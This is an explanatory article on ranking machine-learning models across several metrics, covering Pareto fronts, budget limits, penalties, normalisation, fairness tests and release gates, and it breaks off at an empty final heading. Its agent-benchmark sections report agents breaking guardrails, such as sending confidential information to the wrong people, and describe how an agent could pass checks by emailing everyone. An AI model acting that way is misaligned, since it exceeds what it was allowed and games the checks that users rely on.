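# Ranking machine-learning models on several metrics at once, and what the ranking hides

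## Candidates, objectives, constraints and trade-offs

Model selection is the task of choosing one machine-learning model from several that could do the same job. A hospital might choose among image classifiers, or a software company among language models that could answer its customers. The people choosing want accurate output, but they usually also care about cost, speed, how well the model handles unusual input, and whether it treats different groups of people alike. So they measure each model on several of these criteria and combine the measurements into a single ranking. Websites and benchmark organisers do the same for others and publish the ranking as a leaderboard.

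Ranking models on several metrics requires decisions that the measurements don't determine, and the finished ranking usually doesn't show those decisions. A model may rank near the top because of a decision the reader would not have made.

### Candidates and the score table

A *candidate* is one trained model, or one model with fixed settings, that the chooser could deploy. Many language models now have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes work such as criminal justice, therefore describes each candidate by its model family and a reasoning level from 0 to 4. For example, GPT 5.5, GPT 5.5 (High) and GPT 5.5 (xHigh) count as three candidates.

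Every ranking is made from a *score table*, which has one row per candidate and one column per metric or test. A small real example comes from Arena (2026), a company that ranks AI models on the work its users give them. Its Agent Arena leaderboard covers agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web search or a command line. On 13 August 2026, Arena ranked 49 models there using 1,793,983 user sessions, and displayed both a gain and a cost for sixteen of them. Fifteen were in its ranked list, which had no row for rank 5. The sixteenth, GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh), appeared only in a separate list of models with the best gain for their price.

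| Arena's rank | Candidate | Net improvement | Median cost per task | Candidates with a higher gain and a lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 (High) | +12.19% | $1.78 | none |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | +12.01% | $2.18 | Claude Opus 5 (High) |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 (Max) | +11.95% | $3.31 | Claude Opus 5 (High), Claude Fable 5 (High) |
| 4 | GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | +10.86% | $1.38 | none |
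| 6 | Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | +9.78% | $1.11 | none |
| 7 | GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | +8.90% | $0.97 | none |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | +8.17% | $1.15 | Claude Opus 4.8 (High), GPT 5.5 (xHigh) |
| 9 | GPT 5.5 (High) | +7.73% | $0.74 | none |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | +7.66% | $0.69 | none |
| 11 | Qwen3.8 Max | +7.61% | $0.38 | none |
| 12 | Claude Sonnet 5 (High) | +7.14% | $0.92 | GPT 5.5 (High), Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max |
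| 13 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +6.89% | $0.84 | GPT 5.5 (High), Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max |
| 14 | GLM 5.2 (Max) | +6.74% | $0.21 | none |
| 15 | GPT 5.5 | +6.35% | $0.43 | Qwen3.8 Max, GLM 5.2 (Max) |
| 16 | Grok 4.5 | +6.19% | $0.22 | GLM 5.2 (Max) |
| not listed | GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | +4.28% | $0.04 | none |

The gain is net improvement. Arena randomly assigns a language model to each session, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments, so it can estimate how outcomes change when a particular model runs the session instead of a random draw from all the models. A model at 0% does as well as the random draw. Arena (2026) estimates the change separately for five signals and averages the results. The signals are whether the user marks the task a success, whether praise outnumbers complaints, whether the agent fixes what the user corrects, how quickly it recovers from a command-line error,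 and whether it tries to call tools that do not exist. The gain column is therefore already an aggregate before anyone compares it with cost.

The cost column shows the median cost of a task over the previous seven days. Arena counts at most the first three tasks of a session, because the model reprocesses the accumulated conversation at every turn, which makes later tasks cost more. An average over all tasks would make a model look expensive merely because users kept working with it. A model with a low list price per token can still have a high cost per task if it takes more steps or needs more turns to satisfy the user.

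The figures are from August 2026 and are too old to use for choosing a model now. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers only coding tasks, listed 69 models, with Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) first at $33.11 per task. Arena's overall list of the models with the best gain for their price, published after 19 October, contains none of the sixteen models. The August gains can't be compared directly with the later ones. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the company redefined the signal for handling corrections on 30 September and the one for command-line errors on 12 October. The baseline also changed, because it is a random draw from a set of models that is now newer. The August figures are still suitable for worked examples.

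### Objectives and constraints

An *objective* is a metric on which more (or less) is always better. If net improvement is an objective, 12.19% beats 12.01%, however small the difference. A *constraint* is a limit that a candidate must meet, and improvement beyond that limit doesn't count. For example, a budget of $1.00 per task excludes six of the sixteen candidates. Among the remaining ten, GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh), at $0.04, gets no credit for being cheaper than GPT 5.5 (xHigh), at $0.97.

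The same metric can be an objective or a constraint. *RouteAlign* (2026), a method for sending each request to a suitable language-model service, scores a service by its expected quality minus λ times its expected cost, where the application's owner sets λ. Cost is an objective there, so a sufficiently good service can make up for being expensive. Separate eligibility rules decide which services enter the comparison, and high quality can't make up for failing them. Komarla and Szymanski let the team that deploys the system either give cost a weight or replace the weight with a hard budget.

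The team's choice changes which model wins. If net improvement is the only objective and cost does not matter, Claude Opus 5 (High) wins. With the $1.00 limit, GPT 5.5 (xHigh) wins, with a gain 3.29 percentage points lower. Whether a cost such as $1.78 is an objective or a constraint depends on the buyer's situation, for instance on whether there is a fixed budget.

### Dominated candidates and the Pareto front

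Some models can be compared without deciding how much extra gain is worth a dollar. Claude Opus 5 (High) has a gain of 12.19% at $1.78, so it is better on both metrics than Claude Fable 5 (High), which is second on Arena's list with 12.01% at $2.18. A candidate is *dominated* when another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Formally, if every metric f is defined so that higher is better (by negating cost, for example), A dominates B when f_i(A) ≥ f_i(B) for every metric i and f_j(A) > f_j(B) for at least one metric j.

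Claude Opus 5 (Max), third on the list, is dominated as well. It is the same model as the winner at a higher effort setting, and it costs 86% more per task for a slightly smaller gain. So a shortlist of the top three contains only one sensible choice on these metrics, as long as the winner is available.

That last condition is important because whether a model is dominated depends on the rows and columns of the score table. If a company cannot use Claude Opus 5 (High), say because its supplier does not offer it, nothing left in the table dominates Claude Fable 5 (High). Arena also ranks models separately for three kinds of work, and Claude Opus 5 (Max) came first in the Chat category, which includes creative writing and everyday research. With a Chat column added to the table, that model is no longer dominated.

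The *Pareto front*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. In the example table it has nine members, the rows with "none" in the last column. Moving to a cheaper model on the front always lowers the gain, but by amounts that vary a lot. Switching from Qwen3.8 Max to GLM 5.2 (Max) saves 17 cents per task and lowers the gain by 0.87 percentage points. Switching from GLM 5.2 (Max) to GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) saves another 17 cents and lowers it by 2.46 points. Several public leaderboards now plot such a front of performance against cost beside their ranked list.

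Definitions of dominance differ slightly over ties. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) uses a stricter definition than usual, under which A dominates B only if A is better on every metric. If two models tie on mathematics and one writes better code, the usual definition drops the other. Shan and colleagues keep it, because a user who only needs mathematics has no performance reason to discard it and may want to decide by price. No two candidates in the August table tie on gain or cost, so both definitions keep the same nine.

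### Why several metrics give only a partial order

A single metric either ranks two candidates or ties them. When there are two metrics, and A is better on one and B on the other, the data do not determine a winner. The sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, and one candidate dominates the other in only 14 of them. In the other 106, one candidate has the higher gain and the other has the lower cost. Dominance is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs consistently and leaves the rest unranked.

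*COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) treats each model as a list of numbers. Lists of two or more numbers have no natural ordering from best to worst, so the person deciding has to supply one. In the paper's example, a user of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of language models, compares 2,148 models on six performance benchmarks and the carbon dioxide emitted in use, and 487 of them remain on the front. The same problem occurs in small sets. *PRISM* (2025) reports quality, response time and cost for 11 configurations of the PRISM system, which finds passages in financial documents, and 6 of them are on the front.

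Adding metrics generally makes it harder to pick a best model, though more precise measurement can help. A candidate dominates a rival only if it does at least as well on every metric, so each new metric is another chance to fail. Leaving exact ties aside, a new metric can add candidates to the Pareto front but never remove one, and with enough metrics nearly every candidate is on it. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three models answering questions on formal logic. GPT-4 was the most accurate (0.65, against 0.49 for Qwen1.5 and 0.40 for GPT-3.5), Qwen1.5 was the fastest, and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. Because each model was best on one metric, none was dominated.

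An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns the score table into one ordered list. Gordienko and colleagues call it a benchmark operator and define it as a function that takes the rankings under each metric and returns one overall ranking. Other rules use the scores directly. Arena, for example, sorts by net improvement and ignores cost. Another possible rule is to subtract five percentage points from net improvement for every dollar of cost, then sort by the result. Under that rule, Qwen3.8 Max comes first (7.61 − 5 × 0.38 = 5.71), and Claude Opus 5 (High) drops to eleventh with 3.29. Grok 4.5 comes third, ahead of seven models on the front, even though it is dominated.

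Neither rule is mistaken. Both rank every dominated candidate below the ones that dominate it, as any reasonable rule should. They disagree about the 106 open pairs because one treats a dollar as worth nothing and the other treats it as worth five points. The August data cannot settle which is right, since the value of a dollar depends on the buyer. Javaloy and colleagues stress that people always make such a choice when they pick a model, whether or not they state it. Any full ranking of these sixteen candidates therefore depends on a judgement as well as the measurements.

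An evaluation could publish only the front, without ranking the models on it. This is more honest about what the data establish, and it works well enough for nine candidates, but with 487 it leaves the user most of the work of choosing. The front can also contain models that hardly anybody would want. Weighted scores cannot select every model on it, and in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) only 5 of the 11 models on one front ever ranked first across up to 100 million randomly drawn sets of preferences. Ranking can therefore be justified, provided readers can find out which judgement went into it.

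### Where the information goes

A ranking can lose information at six stages. Filtering removes whole rows from the table. *HoliBench* (2026), a toolkit for running models on connected devices, discards every configuration that breaks a hard limit before it ranks the rest, and a limit of $0.21 per task would remove Grok 4.5 for exceeding it by one cent. Rescaling puts points and dollars on a common scale, often by setting the best value in the table to 1 and the worst to 0, so how cheap a model looks depends on the price of the most expensive one. Combining the rescaled metrics into one number hides whether a model won on quality or on price, unless the ranker also publishes the weights. Averaging within a metric, which happens earlier, hides how a model's results vary across tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 (High) was eighth overall in August but third for Chat, and Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues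 (2026) calculated in *Lost in Aggregation* that a model in sixth place on every one of a benchmark's 51 datasets could still rank first on average. The choice of metrics comes before all these steps, and anything left unmeasured has no effect on the order. The August table has no column for speed, so a slow model loses nothing by it. Finally, a rank omits the uncertainty in the measurements. Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate of gain, but GPT 5.5 (High) ranks one place above Claude Opus 4.7 on a difference of 0.07 percentage points.

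## Constraints: limits that exclude candidates before they are ranked

The usual method is to set a limit on every metric except one, drop the candidates that fail any limit, and rank the rest on the remaining metric. In symbols, the chooser maximises f(c) over the candidates c with g_j(c) ≤ L_j for every limited metric j. Andrew Ng (2018) teaches this method in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers. He calls the limited metrics "satisficing", because a candidate only has to be good enough on them, and the remaining one "optimizing". In his example, classifier A is 90% accurate and takes 80 milliseconds, B is 92% accurate and takes 95, and C is 95% accurate and takes 1,500. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, C is excluded and B ranks first because it is more accurate than A.

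Ng offers a limit on running time as an alternative to a formula such as accuracy − 0.5 × running time, which he finds unnatural. With such a formula, the winner can depend on the unit of time. In his example, A wins when time is in milliseconds, scoring 50 against 44.5 for B and −655 for C. When time is in seconds, C wins with 94.25. B wins in neither case. A limit excludes the same candidates whether it is written as 100 milliseconds or 0.1 seconds.

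Someone still has to choose the limits. Some have a practical basis, such as the memory of the phone that will run the model. Others are arbitrary round numbers, but they can affect which model is chosen just as much.

### The order of checks

Filtering can save a lot of measurement. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for deciding how to run a trained model, where each candidate is a combination of numerical precision, software and batch size. The algorithm checks accuracy and memory first, because a team can get these with little effort from a validation run and the model's size. Only candidates that pass are tested for latency and energy on the target hardware, which takes much more effort. The algorithm then removes dominated candidates and picks the one with the highest weighted index of accuracy, throughput,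 power and memory.

The same paper reports results for ResNet-152, an image classifier, under five software frameworks on one small computer. Accuracy ranges from 72.0% to 76.6%. If the team first applies a minimum of 75%, only PyTorch and TensorRT remain, so it times two frameworks instead of five. The order of checks doesn't affect which candidates survive, since each must pass all of them. But the team never times the three rejected frameworks, so it can't tell how much speed it would gain from a slightly looser accuracy limit.

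Removing dominated candidates before the final choice can delete a candidate that the index would score higher than the one that dominates it. Singh and colleagues offer a proof that this can't happen with their index, but they define dominance by accuracy, latency, memory and energy, while the index uses throughput in place of latency and power in place of energy. The proof works only if the metrics in each pair always rank candidates in the same order, and in the paper's own data they don't. On ResNet-152, TensorRT is more accurate than PyTorch, faster on a single image (2.28 against 9.24 milliseconds) and uses less energy per image (0.065 against 0.201 joules), so it dominates PyTorch, leaving memory aside. But PyTorch has higher throughput (932 against 652) and draws less power (21.8 against 28.3 watts), so with equal weights its index is about 80% higher, and the algorithm would delete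 it before computing the index.

### When nothing passes

A filter can also exclude every candidate. In the August table, four candidates have a gain of at least 10% and ten cost at most $1.00 per task, but none meets both limits. A selection procedure therefore needs a rule for this case.

*Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (SinapisAI, 2026) describes a scheduler that assigns each request to an endpoint, meaning one provider's installation of a model. The scheduler predicts each endpoint's latency and keeps those whose prediction is no more than the target times a tolerance factor. The default factor is 1.2, so a 10-second target allows predictions of up to 12 seconds. If no endpoint passes, the scheduler moves to a separately marked best-effort tier, where it first considers endpoints with little performance history, then those with none. If that yields nothing, it reports a failure.

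SinapisAI uses other rules elsewhere in the same system when no model passes the limits. If no model fits the remaining budget, its model selector reports the unmet constraints. In its test of selectors on a fixed benchmark, SinapisAI instead takes the model with the lowest predicted cost, even though that model is over budget. The result can therefore be an answer of uncertain speed, no answer, or an answer that costs too much. Someone reading a log of only the chosen models could not tell whether they had passed the limits, so the separate mark on the best-effort tier is useful.

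### The budget cliff

If the limit is $0.95 per task instead of $1.00, the choice from the August table is no longer GPT 5.5 (xHigh), with a gain of 8.90% at $0.97, but GPT 5.5 (High), with 7.73% at $0.74. Taking five cents off the limit loses 1.17 percentage points of gain and cuts the actual cost by 23 cents. The complete list of choices, computed from the figures that Arena published, is:

| Limit per task | Choice | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
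|---|---|---|---|
| below $0.04 | none | – | – |
| $0.04 to $0.20 | GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | +4.28% | $0.04 |
| $0.21 to $0.37 | GLM 5.2 (Max) | +6.74% | $0.21 |
| $0.38 to $0.68 | Qwen3.8 Max | +7.61% | $0.38 |
| $0.69 to $0.73 | Claude Opus 4.7 | +7.66% | $0.69 |
| $0.74 to $0.96 | GPT 5.5 (High) | +7.73% | $0.74 |
| $0.97 to $1.10 | GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | +8.90% | $0.97 |
| $1.11 to $1.37 | Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | +9.78% | $1.11 |
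| $1.38 to $1.77 | GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| $1.78 and above | Claude Opus 5 (High) | +12.19% | $1.78 |

The nine possible choices are the nine members of the Pareto front. A dominated candidate can't be chosen, because the candidate that dominates it fits the same budget. Each member of the front is chosen when the limit equals its cost. Gain rises very unevenly with the limit. Raising the limit from $0.38 to $0.74 adds 0.12 points, and the next 23 cents add 1.17.

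Small changes in a measurement can also decide whether a candidate near the limit is excluded. GPT 5.5 (xHigh) is three cents under the $1.00 limit, and its cost is a median over seven days. If that median rose by four cents, the model would be excluded even though its work was no worse. A candidate can also pass because of noise in the measurement.

How much the exact limit matters depends on the candidates. In Arena's later list of the best gains for the price, GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) costs $0.75 and the next model with a higher gain, GPT-6 Astra (Max), costs $4.12, so every price limit from $0.75 to $4.11 selects GPT-6.1 Sol (Max). In August, limits in that range led to five different choices.

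A table that replaces the cost column with "within budget: yes or no" hides how far each model is from the limit. With a $1.00 limit, Claude Opus 4.8 (High), which is over by 11 cents, gets the same "no" as Claude Opus 5 (Max), which costs $3.31. This may not matter much for a physical limit such as memory, since a model either fits on the device or doesn't. For a budget, the margin is money, and it also determines how soon a price change will reverse the decision. Publishing the measured value beside the limit avoids the problem.

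### Penalties and strict priority

A hard filter is only one way to encode a limit. A penalty lets candidates exceed it and charges them for the excess, for example:

score = net improvement − μ × max(0, cost − limit)

Here μ is the number of percentage points deducted per dollar over the limit. With a $1.00 limit and μ = 5, Claude Opus 4.8 (High) loses 0.55 points for being 11 cents over and wins with 9.23, ahead of GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) with 8.96 and GPT 5.5 (xHigh) with 8.90. At μ = 2, Claude Opus 5 (High) wins despite being 78 cents over. Above μ = 8, the penalty gives the same winner as the hard filter. The penalty removes the abrupt cutoff at the limit, but it requires deciding how many points a dollar is worth, which Ng's method avoids.

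Strict priority, or lexicographic order, compares candidates on the most important metric and uses the next one only to break ties. Exact ties are rare, and in the August table cost would never affect the choice, so a usable version needs a tolerance. The model selector in *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* first drops models that exceed the cost or latency budget. It then finds the highest predicted quality, keeps every model within a set margin of it, and picks the one that uses the fewest resources. With a cost limit of $0.95 and a margin of 0.15 points of gain, this rule selects Qwen3.8 Max, which gains 0.12 points less than GPT 5.5 (High) and costs about half as much.

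| Way to encode the limit | Choice at $1.00 | Choice at $0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter, then highest gain | GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | GPT 5.5 (High) |
| Penalty of 5 points per dollar over the limit | Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | Claude Opus 4.8 (High) |
| Hard filter, then cheapest within 0.15 points of the highest gain | GPT 5.5 (xHigh) | Qwen3.8 Max |

The tolerance can make a full ranking impossible if the chooser applies the rule to pairs of models. Suppose the margin is 0.10 points. Claude Opus 4.7 beats GPT 5.5 (High) because their gains are 0.07 apart and Claude Opus 4.7 is cheaper. Qwen3.8 Max beats Claude Opus 4.7 for the same reason. But GPT 5.5 (High) beats Qwen3.8 Max because its gain is 0.12 points higher, which exceeds the margin. The three models form a cycle, so no ordered list is consistent with the rule. SinapisAI's selector avoids this by comparing every model only with the best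 one, which picks a winner but doesn't rank the other models.

### Zero for a violation

Benchmarks for agents often build the limit into each task. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out office work across simulated business applications, such as email and a customer database. Automatic checks inspect only the final state of the applications. Some check that the agent did what it should, such as emailing the executive team about a new deal, and others check that it did nothing it shouldn't have. Without the second kind, an agent could pass by emailing everyone in the company, because that would include the executive team.

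Zapier, a software company, counts a task on its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* as a success only if every check passes, because businesses don't want half-finished workflows. The fraction of checks passed is a diagnostic and doesn't affect the headline score. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, gives both the strict score and the fraction of checks passed, because the strict score hides most of the change between successive versions of the model.

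Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs the benchmark with a different scoring rule. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the checks into objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are already true and which the agent must not break. A task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail, and otherwise scores the share of objectives the agent completed. An agent that meets nine of ten objectives and breaks no guardrails gets 0.9 under this rule and zero under Zapier's. The model's score is its average over 657 tasks, and it counts for 5% of the company's overall index.

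That average can be the same for quite different kinds of agent. An agent that completes half the objectives of every task and never breaks a guardrail scores 50%, and so does one that completes every objective but breaks a guardrail in half the tasks. The second has done far more work and may also have sent confidential information to the wrong people. Once an agent has broken one guardrail in a task, further violations in that task don't lower the average.

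The launch results from July 2026 contain a real case. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 42.6% and GPT-5.5 (xHigh) 42.1%, which is practically a tie. GPT-5.5 broke 0.66 guardrails per task and Gemini 0.46. Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6% although it completed 73% of objectives. (It handed about 18% of its tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, so even this row describes a mixture of two models.)

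Scores have risen a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard in late November, Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) came first with a score of 79.3% and completed 94% of objectives. The gap between these figures gives a rough idea of how often it broke a guardrail, because a task adds to the gap only if the agent broke a guardrail in it, and adds at most one task's worth. So if both figures are averages over tasks, the agent broke one or more guardrails in at least about 15% of tasks.

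Counting violations alone would be no better, because an agent that does nothing commits no violations. The models with the fewest, at 0.00 per task, are Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, small models that rank far from the top on the work itself. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes the objectives completed and the objectives completed per violation next to the score. Those columns are the best place to start for a reader who cares about violations.

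Setting a task's score to zero after a violation is a hard limit within that task but not across tasks. Good results elsewhere can make up for the zero, so the leader of such a ranking may still break guardrails regularly. An organisation that can't tolerate violations needs a separate limit on their rate. Some benchmarks combine a minimum score with mandatory checks. In *EmailBench* (2026), an agent passes a scenario if it scores at least 0.5 and satisfies every check marked as critical. A high score can't make up for a failed critical check, but a pass with a score of 0.5 counts the same as a pass with a score of 1.

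### Safety thresholds that gate release

Developers of the most capable models treat some safety risks as limits on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI applied the framework to biology in June 2025 and has since said it is applying the same principle to the cyber capabilities of its model Astra. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts from capability levels at which a model would pose severe risks without further mitigation.

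No amount of usefulness compensates for failing such a gate, so it is formally a hard filter. It differs from the $1.00 budget in two ways. The budget is the same for all candidates, whereas the gate is stricter for more capable models. The gate also applies to the model together with its safeguards, so the same model can fail in March and pass in May because the developer has improved those safeguards.

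The limit is also a judgement, because the commitment gives "sufficiently" no fixed value. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Google DeepMind (2025) says its own process includes explicit decisions about whether risks are acceptable. Public rankings normally include only models that passed, so they leave out models that a developer held back, and they don't show whether a model barely passed or was never near a threshold.

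### Fairness as a limit or an objective

Fairness is used both as a constraint and as a ranking metric. A common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a positive decision, such as an invitation to interview. US regulators have long used a limit on a related ratio. Their four-fifths rule of 1978 treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination.

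Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, treat fairness as an objective. They study a hospital or insurer that tries out several models, or human experts, on cases as they arrive and wants to choose one. Each candidate's utility is its accuracy minus λ times its fairness gap, minus its cost in the same units. They describe λ as a normative policy preference, meaning that the stakeholder has to choose it because it can't be learned from the data. Suppose one model has accuracy 0.90 and a gap of 0.10, and another has accuracy 0.88 and a gap of 0.02, at equal cost. The first wins if λ is below 0.25, and the second wins if λ is above it. If the stakeholder instead set a limit on the gap and picked the most accurate model within it, the second would win with a limit of 0.05 and the first with a limit of 0.10.

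US discrimination law has a test that compares a practice with its alternatives instead of applying a fixed limit or a weight. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The plaintiff must first show that a practice, such as using software to screen applicants, has a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can win only by proving that there was a *less discriminatory alternative*, which would serve the same goal with less disparity and which the employer could have found without undue hardship.

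In ranking terms, the contested model's performance becomes the limit and the disparity becomes the objective. The set of candidates is unusually large because it includes models that nobody has trained. Cen and colleagues express the test in terms of the Pareto front of loss (prediction error) and fairness gap. An alternative exists if some model of the same size, trained on as much data, has a loss no higher than the contested model's and a gap smaller by more than a chosen amount δ. If the contested model lies far from the front, it could have been made much fairer without losing performance, and an alternative should have been relatively easy to find. The test is slightly stricter than the legal wording, because a court might accept a small loss of accuracy as comparable performance.

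The practical difficulty is that the plaintiff has to prove this without the employer's computing power, training data or access to the model. Tracing the front directly is even harder than building one alternative, because it means training many large models. The paper's contribution is a formula that bounds the loss along the front for each fairness gap. Only one term in it depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data, so more of either shifts the curve without changing its shape. The plaintiff can therefore:

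1. train a set of small models, as few as seven, with different amounts of pressure towards equal selection rates;
2. measure each one's loss and fairness gap and fit the constants in the formula;
3. extrapolate the curve to the size of the contested model and see how far that model lies from it.

For this, the plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and how much data it was trained on. The plaintiff does not need the model itself, which employers and vendors tend to protect as a trade secret.

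The formula covers one measure of performance, binary cross-entropy loss, and one of fairness, demographic parity. It also assumes that group membership affects outcomes in a particular way and that the best models fit both groups symmetrically in a certain sense. In the experiments the formula still held when these conditions failed, but the data were synthetic, so it is unclear how well the extrapolation would work on a real hiring system.

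Cen and colleagues note that a plaintiff could sometimes take an easier route and point to a competing product that is equally effective and less discriminatory. An employer that compared several vendors and recorded selection rates by group would already have this evidence in its score table. If it had ranked them only on accuracy and price, it would not know whether it had passed over a fairer model. Where no such product exists, the plaintiff has only the estimated front, and Cen and colleagues don't know whether courts would accept it as proof. They suggest it could still support a request for access to the model and its data if courts did not.

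## Putting unlike metrics on one scale

The August table gives gains in percentage points and costs in dollars, so a rule that ranks on both has to combine the two units. If the rule subtracts cost from gain, the winner depends on the unit of money. With cost in dollars, Claude Opus 5 (High) comes first with 12.19 − 1.78 = 10.41. With cost in cents, GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) comes first with 4.28 − 4 = 0.28, and Claude Opus 5 (High) gets −165.81. The same problem arises when combining seconds with accuracy, as in Ng's example of three classifiers.

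*Normalisation* means rescaling metrics with different units or ranges so that a rule can combine them. A candidate's score then no longer depends on the units, but with most methods it depends on which other candidates are in the table.

### Why a shared range is not enough

Metrics can share a range of 0 to 1 without being comparable. Javaloy and colleagues give accuracy and ROC AUC as an example. Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier labels correctly, and ROC AUC is the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On data where 95% of cases are negative, a classifier that treats every case as negative has an accuracy of 0.95 and an AUC of 0.5, so 0.9 is a poor accuracy but a good AUC.

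Two accuracies can be just as hard to compare. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran into this with its Open LLM Leaderboard, which at first averaged raw benchmark scores. The announcement of the second version, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, has an example with two models. Model A scores 0 on a test where it must write out the answer and 52 on a test with two answer options. Model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 and 25, so A is ahead. But random guessing gives about 50 on the two-option test, so neither model has shown any ability there. The new leaderboard uses this formula:

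normalised score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

A now gets 0 and 4, an average of 2. B gets 10 and 0, with the 0 coming from the leaderboard's rule that any score below chance is set to zero. B's average is 5, so it ranks above A.

Hugging Face points out that this normalisation in effect changes the weight of each benchmark. A raw point still counts as one point on the written test but as two on the two-option test. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions with four options, it counts as 1.33, and a raw score of 60% becomes 46.67 in Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*. By raw average, the benchmarks that looked hardest were MATH and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. After normalisation, they were MATH and GPQA, on which most models did little better than guess.

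### Four ways to rescale

People who rank countries on many indicators have the same problem, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists nine ways to normalise. Four of them cover most rankings of models. In this table, x is a candidate's value on a metric where higher is better. Whoever does the ranking reverses metrics such as cost, where lower is better.

| Method | Formula | Keeps | Loses |
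|---|---|---|---|
| Relative difference from a reference r | (x − r) / r | Size of each gap in proportion to r | A common range, and any sensible meaning when r is close to zero |
| Min-max scaling | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Relative sizes of the gaps within the metric | Stability when the best or worst value changes |
| z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Relative sizes of the gaps within the metric | A common range, and stability when any value changes |
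| Percentile rank | number of candidates with a better value / number of candidates | Order | Size of the gaps |

Relative differences only make sense if the metric has a real zero. In an OECD example, one country's temperature as a percentage of a hotter country's rises slightly from one year to the next in Celsius but falls slightly in Fahrenheit. Dollars have a real zero, but net improvement doesn't, because Arena sets 0% at the performance of a random draw from its models. Qwen3.8 Max's net improvement is 62% of Claude Opus 5 (High)'s. If better models joined the pool and every model's net improvement fell by 4 points, that share would drop to 44% (3.61 against 8.19), even though the gap between the two models would be the same.

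A small reference value also inflates every relative difference measured against it. The lowest cost in the August table is $0.04, so Claude Opus 5 (High) has a relative difference of 43.5 in cost, while no candidate's relative difference in gain exceeds 0.65. If the two differences are added, GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) ranks first because it is the cheapest, and gain hardly matters. If GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) is removed from the table, GLM 5.2 (Max) ranks first because it is then the cheapest.

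Dividing each metric by a reference value can leave the metrics with different spreads even when the reference isn't tiny. In *Step 4 Normalisation*, a training course for builders of country indices, Domínguez-Torreiro (2023) divides 27 countries' employment rates by the highest rate and gets values from 0.78 to 1. The same method gives values from 0 to 0.94 for long-term unemployment. With equal weights, long-term unemployment would therefore separate the countries about four times as much as employment.

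Min-max scaling makes every metric run from 0 to 1. Pinchuk (2026) uses it in *TML-bench* to combine the results of ten language models that wrote machine-learning code for four data-science competitions, some scored by AUC and others by prediction error. In one competition, the best median AUC was 0.928 and one weak model got 0.813, so an AUC of 0.920 becomes at least 0.93 on the new scale. If the weak models had been left out and 0.920 had been the lowest result, it would have become 0. Pinchuk notes that the scores are relative in this way.

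A z-score expresses how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean. It has no upper limit, so one extreme result can produce a very high score. The OECD warns that extreme values therefore have a greater effect on the combined index, and suggests leaving out the best and worst individual scores as one remedy. Min-max scaling and z-scores only shift and stretch a metric, so a lopsided distribution stays lopsided. Percentile ranks even out the distribution, and an outlier ranks only one place beyond the next result, however large the gap between them.

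The choice of method does not always matter much. In *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) tested models that predict numbers from tabular data, using 101 datasets. They ranked the models by average rank and by average z-score, and the two rankings had a mean correlation of about 0.97. Averaging over 101 datasets dilutes any odd result, but someone comparing models on only two metrics, such as gain and cost, does not have that benefit.

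### How a dominated model picks the winner

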